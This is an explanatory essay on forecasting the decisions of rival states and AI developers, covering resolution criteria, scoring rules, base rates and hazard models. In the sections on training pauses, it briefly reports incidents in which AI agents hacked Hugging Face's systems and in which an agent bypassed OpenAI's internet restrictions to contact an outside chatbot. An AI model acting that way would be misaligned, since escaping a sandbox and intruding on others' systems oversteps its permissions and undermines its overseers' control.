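# Forecasting the strategic decisions of AI developers and rival states

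## What makes a rival's decision hard to forecast

Forecasting a strategic decision means estimating how likely a particular government or company is to take a particular step by a particular date, such as invading a neighbour, banning an export, releasing an AI model, pausing a training run or withdrawing a safety pledge. Intelligence analysts make these forecasts for governments, companies try to predict what their competitors will do, and prediction markets and forecasting tournaments put the same sort of question to the public. Usually somebody wants the forecast so they can act on it before that date.

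A *discrete strategic decision* is a choice by a state or company that takes account of what others will do and that either happens or does not by a given date. The *rival* is the actor whose decision the forecaster wants to anticipate, whether or not it is hostile. The state example used below is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. A smaller example from AI is whether OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, would publish the largest version of its text-generating model GPT-2 before the end of 2019. OpenAI described the model in February of that year but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. It published that version in November, after releasing smaller versions in stages and watching what people did with them.

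### Decisions and trends

A yes-or-no decision is harder to forecast than the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI models. The best score tends to climb as many laboratories train better systems, so a forecaster can extend the line of past scores and miss by only a few points, while a forecast of a yes-or-no decision can't be nearly right. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that analysts do well when they extrapolate from the present, but that even seasoned ones do little better than chance when they forecast a break from the norm. Timing is even harder to forecast. An analyst can describe the conditions that make a sudden change more likely without being able to say when it will come.

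Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the events themselves.

Trends still matter, because they show when an option becomes available. War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022) quotes the annual report of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which judged that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. After that, the service wrote, "only a political decision is required". Counting troops could establish that readiness, but not whether Russia's leaders would decide to attack.

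### Secrets, and decisions nobody has made yet

Intelligence writers distinguish secrets from mysteries. Prospect's *What can intelligence tell us about Putin's intentions?* (2022) gives the number of tanks Russia has as an example of a secret, a concealed fact that somebody could discover. Future events are mysteries because they have not happened. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, calls discoverable facts "puzzles". In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, he writes that a mystery has no definitive answer because the answer depends on the future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. More information often solves a puzzle, but it can make a mystery harder by burying the useful clues among too many possible threats.

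A rival's decision can be either, and the forecaster may not know which.

Secrecy is one reason a rival's decision is hard to forecast. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), an investigation that draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, found that only a handful of people in the Russian system knew of the plan to invade Ukraine until a couple of weeks before the invasion began. President Putin did not tell even his foreign minister or his spokesman. An analysis of human intelligence in War on the Rocks points out that, as a former KGB officer, he would avoid putting his intentions in writing until the last possible moment. But a large operation involves many people, which makes it harder to hide. The military communications that Western agencies intercepted never mentioned an invasion, but they did include some actions that would have made little sense without one.

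By December 2021, on the same account, Washington and London had a reasonably clear picture of the war plan but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. He may not have decided yet. Officials told The Intercept (2022) that the CIA concluded in classified reports in December and January that he had not committed himself, and that the agency was not convinced he had until February. Yet Taipei Times reports that some CIA analysts, reviewing the evidence afterwards, placed the decision in the first half of 2020.

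Neither date is firm. The officials would not tell The Intercept what intelligence their date was based on, and the outlet acknowledges that Putin may have decided earlier. The 2020 date comes from reinterpreting events that seemed unconnected at the time, including the constitutional amendments that let him stay in power beyond 2024, and anyone who knows the outcome can find earlier events that seem to lead to it.

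A forecaster working in December 2021 had to cover both possibilities, and a little algebra shows how. Let *d* be the probability that the rival has already decided to act, *c* the chance that it then carries the decision through by the deadline, and *m* the chance that a rival who is still undecided chooses to act and does so in time. Then

P(act) = d × c + (1 − d) × m

With invented values of *d* = 0.4, *c* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.3, the forecast is 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54. If a perfectly placed spy then establishes that the rival has not decided, *d* falls to zero and the forecast falls to 0.30, which is still a substantial probability. Anyone who found the CIA's January reports reassuring would have wrongly assumed that a rival was peaceful because it had not yet decided.

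Spies and satellites mostly inform *d*. They help much less with *m*, since the people being watched may not know themselves what they will do. A senior analyst once told Bobby W. that even if he sat in on a foreign cabinet's meeting, he could not necessarily say what that country would do next, because so many players and interests affect the outcome. Forecasters are left with the rival's interests and past behaviour, which have misled them in both directions. Prospect compares two Soviet cases. When Soviet troops massed on the Afghan border in 1979, Western agencies did not predict the invasion that followed, because Afghanistan seemed peripheral to Moscow and the risks seemed high. When troops moved towards Poland a year later, many expected an invasion, because Soviet interests there were far greater and Moscow had used force in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Moscow held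 back and encouraged a Polish general to take power instead.

### Deception and reaction

Rivals also lie. Russia said its build-up in spring 2021 was for training exercises and announced in April that they had ended, but according to The Intercept some of the troops and equipment stayed near the border, which made the next mobilisation quicker. In February 2022, after six hours of talks in the Kremlin, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he had been assured that Russia would not escalate.

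Some of the misleading signals were probably sincere. Dmitry Kozak, Putin's negotiator on Ukraine, spoke often to the Ukrainian president's chief of staff. The Taipei Times suggests that if Kozak helped persuade him that the American warnings were absurd, it was most likely because Kozak believed they were. Studying an envoy doesn't reveal a plan that his leader has not told him. A bluff may also be aimed at someone other than the forecaster. Treverton asks whether Saddam Hussein might have feared his neighbours more than the United States, and so boasted of weapons he did not have. If so, American analysts who treated Iraq's arsenal purely as a question of hardware failed to ask why he would want others to believe in it.

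The usual remedy is to give more weight to acts that would be wasteful if the rival were bluffing. Pentagon analysts warned in late 2021 that the scale and cost of the Russian deployment went well beyond what a bluff required. This was good evidence, but it did not settle the argument. The then French ambassador to Ukraine later said that his side had the same information about the troops but interpreted Putin's thinking differently. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes much the same distinction between the build-up, which nobody could deny, and the intentions, which stayed hidden.

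Unlike a storm, a rival can also change course in response to a forecast. When the US director of national intelligence presented the invasion warning to NATO's intelligence heads in November 2021, some of them feared that a strong response would provoke the attack. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, feared that talk of war would wreck the economy even if Russia never attacked, and suspected that this was Russia's real plan. Treverton describes the extreme case, in which terrorists look for gaps in a country's defences and plan their attack around them, so the threat depends on those defences.

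Forecasts are also hard to score when people act on them. In April 2021 American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech to lay out a case for military action. President Biden telephoned him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and Russia declared the exercises over a day later. It is unclear from the record whether the warning was wrong or the response to it worked, and with hindsight some thought that Putin had merely postponed military action. Repeated warnings that come to nothing also make people less likely to listen, the "boy who cried wolf" problem that RUSI raises about publishing intelligence in advance. A forecaster can reduce the confusion by stating two probabilities, one if those warned act on the warning and one if they do nothing.

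### Companies as rivals

AI developers present the same four difficulties in different proportions. A government preparing an attack hides it, whereas a company usually wants customers, recruits and investors to know its plans, so the forecaster often has a public statement to start from. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it said it would discuss the policy again in six months. But such statements are easy to revise, and they often describe a choice the company has not yet settled, because a late test result or a competitor's launch can still change it.

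Companies' plans also leak, because staff talk to reporters and move between firms. In October 2024 the press reported that OpenAI planned to release a model code-named Orion by December. Sam Altman, its chief executive, dismissed the story as fake news. The model came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. A forecaster who trusted the leak would have correctly expected a release but wrongly predicted that it would happen by the end of 2024.

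AI developers also compete on timing. OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The Estonian estimate of "the second half of February" came from troop readiness, but when forecasting AI releases it helps to consider other companies' calendars as well as the developer's own readiness.

Developers of large models depend on investors because computing power requires a great deal of money. This gives developers a reason to ship products and avoid announcing delays. Releases may therefore be easier to forecast than pauses, though this is inferred from incentives and needs checking against results.

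AI companies also have a short history. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Analysts of Soviet policy at least had earlier interventions to compare, and they still misjudged Poland. Forecasters have few past cases of a company dropping a safety pledge or halting a training run, and the companies have changed so much in size and wealth that an early case may be a poor guide to a later one.

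### Stating and scoring a probability

Since nobody can remove this uncertainty, a useful forecast expresses it as a number. That number should be scored by a rule that rewards honesty, but two obvious rules reward sounding certain. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, imagine an analyst in spring 2012 who thinks Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, is 60% likely to survive the year. If her superiors count correct predictions, she does best by saying he will stay, which earns 0.6 of a point on average. If they award her the probability she gave to whatever happens, an honest 60/40 answer earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while claiming to be certain he will stay earns 0.6.

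The *Brier score* avoids this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For someone who believes *p* and states *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. The Syria analyst expects 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.40 if she says 100%.

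Here are five invented forecasts.

| Event, by the deadline | Stated probability | Outcome | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A bans a chip export | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Company B releases a model | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Company C releases a model | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| State D invades a neighbour | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Company E pauses training | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

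The squared errors add up to 0.69, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.138. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A bolder forecaster who turned each 70% into 100% and each 10% into 0% would have called four of the five correctly but scored 0.20, because the one miss would have added 1 to the sum.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of the three events at 70%, two happened, or 67%, and neither of the two at 10% did. That is about as close as five cases permit. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The events that happened had an average forecast of 0.70 and the others 0.30, a gap of 0.40. Two of the five events occurred, so a forecaster who said 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but shown no discrimination, and would have scored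 0.24. Five questions are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because one outcome can change the score substantially. If Company C had released its model, the original score would have dropped from 0.138 to 0.058. Small samples and forecasts of dates need additional methods.

### The forecaster's steps

The forecaster first writes a question with a deadline and *resolution criteria*, the rules that settle whether the event happened. They then choose a *reference class*, a set of comparable past cases, and use the *base rate*, how often the event occurred in that set, as a first probability, adjusted for the time remaining. Next they consider what the rival believes, what it wants, and how often an actor like that would choose to act. Having people play the parties to the conflict, or comparing the case closely with a few similar ones, can provide a second opinion. Before settling on a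 number, the forecaster checks whether they have neglected other explanations in favour of one, and combines the result with forecasts from colleagues, markets or AI systems. They record the number with its date, revise it when new evidence arrives, and score it after the deadline.

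## Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast is only worth scoring if people who disagree about what happened can still agree on the answer to the question. Resolution criteria make this possible by specifying who has to act, what counts as the act, how much of it is enough, the deadline, and who decides the answer. They also cover partial acts and acts that go by another name.

### The actor and the act

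A forecaster should check which developers a question covers before looking for a base rate, because each additional developer gives the event another chance to happen. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a pause lasting several weeks about two weeks later, making it the second of the leading laboratories to do so. OpenAI's announcement would have settled a question about whether "any leading developer" would pause training, but a question about Anthropic would have stayed open.

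The act needs to be defined just as carefully. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) depended on the model's announcement, while *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) depended on its release. Both questions resolved at 17:00 on 7 August 2025, because OpenAI announced and released the model together. For the largest version of GPT-2, the same two wordings would have resolved nine months apart. They would also have resolved differently on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the company's next model in detail while promising only to make it available "soon".

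### What counts as a release

Even "available" can be read in several ways. The most careful rules come from Manifold, a prediction market where people trade shares in outcomes, mostly for play money, and the share price serves as the probability. To count under Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?*, the model had to be free to anyone or available to any paying consumer in at least four of nine listed countries. The access rule excludes a release to invited testers or business customers. The country rule excludes a trial in one country but doesn't require a worldwide launch. Five of the nine countries are outside Europe, so OpenAI could have withheld the model from all of Europe and the answer would still have been Yes.

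A text-only release was enough to settle the question, so a late voice or image feature could not delay the answer. A staged release, in which OpenAI released a model smaller than the largest version of GPT-5, did not count. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 this way, and without the rule traders could have argued for months over whether the first small version counted.

Another rule covered restricted access, for instance if OpenAI lacked the computing power to serve everyone at once. Most of the paying accounts that had existed a week before the deadline then had to be able to use the model, again in four countries. Counting only those accounts keeps a rush of new subscribers at launch from changing the proportion. A weakness of the rule is that only OpenAI knows what share of its accounts has access, so outsiders would have had to guess unless the company published it.

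Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* used a different standard. It excluded anonymous test versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and previews like the one of GPT-4 that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service. The model also had to be free or available at a reasonable cost, such as the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5 the way it launched GPT-4.5, at first only to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month, the launch would probably have met the "any consumer willing to pay" rule, but traders could have argued about whether $200 a month was a "reasonable cost".

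The same market had a rule about names, because Sam Altman had said he was not sure OpenAI would use the name GPT-5. A model with another name would count only if the company made clear that it was the one everybody had been expecting. A question about "Orion" would have needed a similar rule, because that model was released as GPT-4.5. The rules also allowed later changes "to better match the spirit of the question". This helps when something happens that the author had not foreseen, but traders then also have to predict how the author will interpret the question's spirit.

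### The deadline and the source

A date needs a time zone. The first Manifold market used "anywhere on earth", which means a day ends only when it has ended in the last time zone, twelve hours behind Greenwich. A start date also helps, because it stops people from counting an earlier act.

The public may also hear of an act some time after it happens. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted the training of its most advanced models on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. A judge who settled the question "Will OpenAI resume training by 15 October?" on 16 October would have found no evidence and wrongly answered No. The criteria should state whether the date of the act or of its disclosure counts, and how long the judge waits for late news.

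Judges also need to know which account to trust. According to a Fortune (2026) headline, OpenAI was pausing "AI training" for two weeks, but the article's text referred to "some aspects" of it. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), referred to a single run. Both outlets were describing the same company post. The post is the better source for the scope of a pause, although the company chose its words and outsiders can seldom check them.

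### Two answers to "Will OpenAI pause training?"

That post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some small experimental runs.

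The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. (Inference means running a trained model.) The company also decided never to resume training the model involved, so a careful question would have to cover permanent cancellation as well as a pause.

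Consider two ways of asking about these events:

- Version A: Will OpenAI announce, between 1 July and 30 September 2026, that it has paused any training of its frontier models, citing safety or security?
- Version B: Will OpenAI begin, between the same dates, a pause of at least 14 consecutive days in all training of its frontier models, citing safety or security?

Version A resolves Yes on 18 August, the date of the post. Version B resolves No. The August pause lasted long enough, but OpenAI later described it as covering only "certain frontier training". The September pause covered more, but only 11 days passed between the incident and the restart. Both versions still need a definition of "frontier models", such as a minimum amount of computing power.

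Existing questions about a pause in AI development ranged from loose to strict. The loosest was Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a contract on whether any of four companies would pause "any AI research training or development" before 2027, with the New York Times as the source. Taken literally, that wording would be satisfied if one company stopped one experiment. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* was much stricter and covered all training runs above a certain size. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied that question and added that the length of the pause did not matter. A third type, in a list of Manifold questions for 2026, required an agreement involving frontier companies and a pause of at least a month.

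The table applies each wording to OpenAI's two pauses, ignoring the original deadlines.

| Wording | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Any training or development (Solflare) | Yes, if the newspaper reported it | Yes, if the newspaper reported it |
| Announced pause of all runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | No | Arguable |
| Agreement, at least a month (Manifold) | No | No |

The September entry in the second row is arguable because OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. "With tool-use" may apply only to inference, in which case all training of the most capable models stopped, or also to training, in which case runs without tools could have continued. "Most capable" also doesn't specify a size, and a large model early in its training might not be capable yet.

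The two real wordings also treat motives differently. The Solflare contract required a pause "for safety reasons", but outsiders can't see a company's reasons. The Metaculus question required the company to cite safety, which anyone can check, but it would also count a company that paused to save money and claimed safety as the reason. Readers can infer little about one of these questions from the probability forecasters gave another.

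### Invasions and agreements

In January 2026, the prediction market Polymarket and some of its traders disagreed over the meaning of "invade". Traders had wagered more than $10.5 million of real money, across several deadlines, on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. On 3 January, US special forces seized the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him away. Traders who had bet on an invasion expected to be paid. Polymarket refused, and the implied probability on the contract fell below 5%, Quartz reported.

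The contract would resolve to Yes only if the United States began an offensive intended to take control of at least part of Venezuela's territory. Blaze Media's *Polymarket bettors RAGE as the app says Maduro's capture doesn't count* (2026) reports that the nearest deadline covered the period from 3 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. In a note added to the rules after the raid, Polymarket called the raid a "snatch-and-extract mission" and said that President Trump's statement that the United States would "run" Venezuela did not alone make it an invasion.

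Traders quoted in Futurism's *War Profiteers Furious After Polymarket Refuses to Pay Out* accused Polymarket of changing the rules. Polymarket had the better case on the wording, since seizing one man and leaving does not establish control of territory. But the criteria depended on what the operation was *intended* to do, and the president's remark was evidence of intent. The designated source, "a consensus of credible sources", did not help much, because reporters could agree on every fact of the raid and still disagree about what to call it.

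A better question would have been about something observable. "Will US ground forces enter Venezuela without its government's consent?" would have resolved Yes on 3 January, while "Will US forces hold any Venezuelan town or military base for 72 consecutive hours?" would not have. Polymarket did settle a simpler contract, on whether US forces would be in Venezuela, as Yes. Fortune (2026) describes both that contract and the invasion contract in a report on a man who, the Justice Department alleges, bet on the raid using classified information from its planning. He also bet Yes on the invasion contract, although he could not have known from the raid's planning how Polymarket would classify it.

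So anyone forecasting such a contract is also forecasting the judge. Let *f* be the probability of a clear case, *g* the probability of a borderline one, and *r* the chance that the judge counts a borderline case as a Yes. Then

P(resolves Yes) = f + g × r

With invented values of *f* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.20, the forecast is 0.07 if *r* is 0.1 and 0.17 if *r* is 0.6. Two people with identical views about the war could therefore give forecasts ten percentage points apart. Tighter criteria reduce *g*, so the guess about *r* matters less.

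Questions about agreements raise the same problem. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract that was in dispute in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not meet the requirement of a "permanent" peace. Nobody can observe permanence by a deadline, but a judge can check whether both governments signed a text and whether that text has an expiry date.

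### Conditional questions

A forecaster who wants to know how a rival would respond to a particular act can use a conditional question, "if X acts, will Y?" It calls for one probability if the condition is met and another if it isn't. Once the condition resolves, the site annuls the branch that didn't happen and scores only the other, so half of the answer always goes untested. Forecasters do the same thing less formally when they give one probability for when people act on a warning and another for when they do nothing.

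In the Metaculus question pair *US-China war before 2035?*, will_aldred made the question of war conditional on a development involving American sea-launched cruise missiles. Six forecasters put the chance of war at 10% if the condition was met and 4% if it was not. The condition was met, so Metaculus annulled the question with the 4% forecast.

It would be easy to conclude that the missiles add six points to the risk of war. The figures don't establish that. Suppose tension between the two countries is equally likely to be high or low, and that the chance of war is 12% when it is high and 2% when it is low, with or without the missiles. Suppose also that the United States meets the missile condition 80% of the time under high tension and 20% of the time under low tension. Then

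P(war | missiles) = 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.10

P(war | no missiles) = 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.04

These invented numbers reproduce both forecasts exactly, even though the missiles are only a sign of tension and have no effect themselves. The same caution applies to "If OpenAI pauses training, will Anthropic?" Anthropic disclosed its pause soon after OpenAI did, but it had paused because of incidents involving its own models, which became public in late July. It might well have paused even if OpenAI had kept training.

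### Narrow questions in place of a broad one

Some important questions are too vague or too secret to settle. "Will the United States integrate AI into nuclear command?" is both. Participants at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) broadly agreed that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing, so on a loose reading the answer is already Yes. On a stricter reading, the public may never learn the answer. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) finds both the United States and China opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command.

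One way round this is to ask several narrow questions that public documents can settle. Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm* (2021) was about whether the Pentagon's next statement of nuclear policy would affirm that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. It resolved Yes in October 2022. Other narrow questions might cover a joint statement with China or a budget line for AI in early warning.

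Even this one took some interpretation. The review, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, commits the United States to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. That may not mean that *only* humans make the decision, since the person in the loop might simply approve what a machine recommends.

The bigger loss is that the narrow questions measure what governments declare, while the broad one was about what their systems do. If *B* is the broad fact and *N* the narrow event,

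P(B) = P(B | N) × P(N) + P(B | not N) × (1 − P(N))

Forecasters can be scored on P(N). The two conditional probabilities link the document to the practice, and they cannot be tested against outcomes if the practice stays secret. Adding narrow questions helps only if they cover different parts of the broad one. For example, five questions about official statements could all resolve Yes while an early-warning system that no statement mentions comes to depend on AI.

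## Setting a first probability and spreading it over time

Once the question is well written, a forecaster needs a starting probability, which is usually the base rate in a reference class of similar past cases. The evidence that this helps comes from forecasting in general. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review from the American foreign-policy think tank fp21, cites a study in which geopolitical forecasts were more accurate than random guessing, by 36% for untrained people and 41% for people with an hour of training. Thomas Scherer, who wrote the review, gives special credit to training in comparison classes and base rates. Many geopolitical events aren't decisions by a rival, so the gain for strategic decisions alone could be larger or smaller.

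### Two reference classes for one decision

The widest reference class for an invasion is every pair of countries. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since 1946. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so even in that year only about 0.04% of pairs were fighting. The figure is rough because some of those wars had begun earlier and some involved more than two countries.

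In *Revenge of the Experts*, Rao (2026) calls this kind of base rate almost useless, because most pairs of countries have no active dispute and no urgent decision to make. Rao recommends counting crises instead, using the International Crisis Behavior project's database. The database includes cases in which leaders perceive a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, roughly a quarter involved no violence, a third involved minor clashes, another quarter involved serious clashes, and 17% reached full-scale war.

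| Reference class | Event | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of UN members, in 2025 | Conflict between the two | about 0.04% |
| Crises since 1945 | Full-scale war | 17% |
| Crises since 1945 | Serious clashes or full-scale war | about 42% |
| Crises that opened with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation | Serious clashes or full-scale war | about 19% |
| Crises in which leaders saw the threat as existential | Serious clashes or full-scale war | about 69% |

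Russia's build-up in late 2021 fits both of the last two rows, because it opened with troop movements and the threat to Ukraine was existential. A forecaster could therefore defend either 19% or 69% as a first probability.

One way to combine them is through odds, p/(1 − p). The odds of serious clashes or war were 0.724 across all crises. They were 0.324 times as high in crises that opened with a nonviolent military move and 3.07 times as high in existential ones. Multiplying 0.724 × 0.324 × 3.07 gives odds of 0.72, or a probability of 42%, the same as the rate across all crises. This assumes that the opening move and the stakes are independent evidence, which may well be false. Counting the crises in the database that have both features would be better, although there are fewer of them, which makes their base rate less reliable.

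The base rate should also cover the same kind of event as the forecast. Someone forecasting a full-scale invasion should start closer to 17% than 42%, because the higher figure includes serious clashes that stopped short of war.

The crisis class is hard to apply in real time, because a forecaster has to judge whether a tense week already counts as a crisis, whereas researchers who compile a database know how each dispute ended. If the researchers overlooked some disputes that died down early, the published rates are too high for live forecasts. Base rates also change over time. PRIO counted eight conflicts in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, so an average over several quiet decades would have been too low for 2025.

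### The constant-hazard formula

A base rate rarely covers the same length of time as the question. Suppose a government has tightened its chip export rules four times in five years, and the question is whether it will do so again in the next three months. The *hazard rate*, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here λ is 4/5, or 0.8 a year. If it stays constant, the probability of at least one event in a period of length *t* is

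P = 1 − exp(−λt)

Three months is a quarter of a year, so λt is 0.2 and P is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%.

The formula comes from cutting the period into *n* short slices, each with a λt/n chance of a rule change. The chance of no change in any slice is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter. For short periods, the probability of at least one change is close to λt, here 20%. For longer periods it falls further below λt, because some years would contain two changes and others none. A hazard of 0.8 a year gives 33% for six months, 55% for one year and 80% for two.

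The same arithmetic converts a published forecast to a different deadline. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that an AI forecasting system at RAND, an American think tank, gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The article appeared in mid-May, when about seven and a half months of the year were left. If the hazard is constant, the chance for the first three of those months is 1 − 0.8^(3/7.5), or about 9%.

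The probability that something will happen by a deadline also needs to fall as time runs out. If the chance of a new export rule within three months starts at 18%, then after two months without one, the chance for the last month is about 6%. A forecaster who stayed at 18% would have tripled the hazard rate without any new evidence.

### When the hazard rises or falls

Rivals seldom act at a constant rate. If the hazard changes, the forecaster divides the period into stretches and adds up the products:

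P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …))

Suppose a forecaster at the start of February 2022 shared the Estonian intelligence service's view that Russian forces would be ready in the second half of the month. With invented hazards of 0.02 a month until mid-February and 0.6 a month from then until the end of March, the total hazard is 0.01 + 0.90 = 0.91, and the probability of an invasion by the end of March is 60%. A constant hazard with the same total also gives 60% by then, but it gives 20% for the first half of February instead of 1%, a difference that would matter to anyone deciding when to evacuate an embassy.

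The hazard is higher once troops are mobilised than in peacetime, because there is no longer a delay while they mobilise, but it may be no higher than in other crises. In Rao's figures, crises that began with verbal, political or economic acts escalated about 23% of the time, slightly more often than those that began with mobilisations or shows of force.

A finished model, especially one the company has announced, is an AI developer's nearest equivalent to mobilised troops. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after promising it "soon". But finishing a model doesn't guarantee a quick release. OpenAI waited nine months to release the largest GPT-2.

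A country's risk of a new war falls the longer it stays at peace. The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) reports that the forecasting project ConflictForecast found about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one ending in the same country. After ten years of peace, the chance of a new conflict drops sharply.

Waiting can also lower the hazard by revealing something about the rival. Suppose a rival that has massed troops is equally likely to be bluffing, with a hazard of zero, or serious, with a hazard of 1 a month. The average hazard is 0.5 a month. After two quiet months, the chance that the rival is serious drops from 50% to 12%, and the average hazard drops to 0.12 a month. This reasoning fails if a serious rival would have waited anyway. Quiet in January 2022 was weak evidence of a Russian bluff, because an army that would not be ready until late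 February would have been just as quiet.

### Two intervals between flagship models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The intervals between them were 877 and 392 days. On the day of Astra's release, a forecaster might want the probability that the next flagship model will arrive within a year. Each row of the table applies the constant-hazard formula to a defensible reading of this history.

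| Cases counted | Hazard per year | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both intervals (two releases in 1,269 days) | 0.58 | 44% |
| Only the interval before GPT-5 | 0.42 | 34% |
| Only the interval before Astra | 0.93 | 61% |
| Both intervals, with GPT-4.5 as a flagship too (three releases in 1,269 days) | 0.86 | 58% |

The choice of row alone moves the forecast by 27 percentage points, and the uncertainty within each row is larger still. Even if flagship releases did follow a constant hazard, a 95% confidence interval based on two gaps between releases would run from 0.07 to 1.6 releases a year, putting the chance of a release within a year between 7% and 80%.

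The second interval was less than half as long as the first, but this is only weak evidence of acceleration. If the hazard had never changed, two random intervals would differ by at least this ratio 62% of the time. (For a ratio *r*, the chance is 2/(1 + r), and here *r* is 877/392, or 2.24.) Real releases are probably more regular than random events, because each model takes months to train and test, so the shortening is somewhat more informative than the 62% implies, but not enough to justify extrapolating to a third interval of 175 days.

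The hazard should also be low just after a launch and rise later, because OpenAI has to train and test the next model. The constant-hazard formula, using both intervals, gives a 5% chance of another flagship within 30 days of Astra, which looks too high when both earlier gaps lasted more than a year. Two intervals are too few to show how quickly the hazard rises. News about the next model, such as whether OpenAI has finished training it, would soon be more informative than the release history.

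### Acts with no precedent

When the event has never happened, the base rate is zero, and a forecast of zero claims too much. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a replacement. Suppose that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every frequency *p* from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After *n* cases without the event, each *p* gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing *n* misses in a row. The weighted average of *p* is the probability for the next case:

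P = 1/(n + 2)

The People's Republic of China has never invaded the main island of Taiwan. Counting the 76 full years from 1950 to 2025 as cases gives a probability of 1/78, or 1.3%, for an invasion in the next year. The forecaster could instead count the crises in the Taiwan Strait, which began in 1954, 1958, 1995 and, on many lists, 2022. Four crises without an invasion give a probability of 1/6, or 17%, that the next crisis will include one.

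The 17% and 1.3% estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the 17% applies only once a crisis has started. Four crises in 76 years imply about a 5% chance of a new crisis in an ordinary year, and 5% × 17% is roughly 0.9%, not far from 1.3%. The unit of time also makes little difference, provided the forecaster applies the rule to the whole period. After ten years without an event, the rule gives 8% for the next year if the cases are years and 9% if they are months.

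The choice matters more when the cases differ in kind. Neither of OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 stopped all frontier training for 14 consecutive days. If each pause is a case, the chance that the next one will go that far is 1/4. If each calendar year is a case, and outsiders know of no such halt from 2016 to 2025, the chance for the following year is 1/12. The years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 arguably shouldn't count, because OpenAI had little frontier training to stop. Leaving them out raises the figure to 1/8. Converting the 1/4 into a yearly figure would require a stable rate of pauses, which can't be estimated from two pauses in two months after a decade with none on record.

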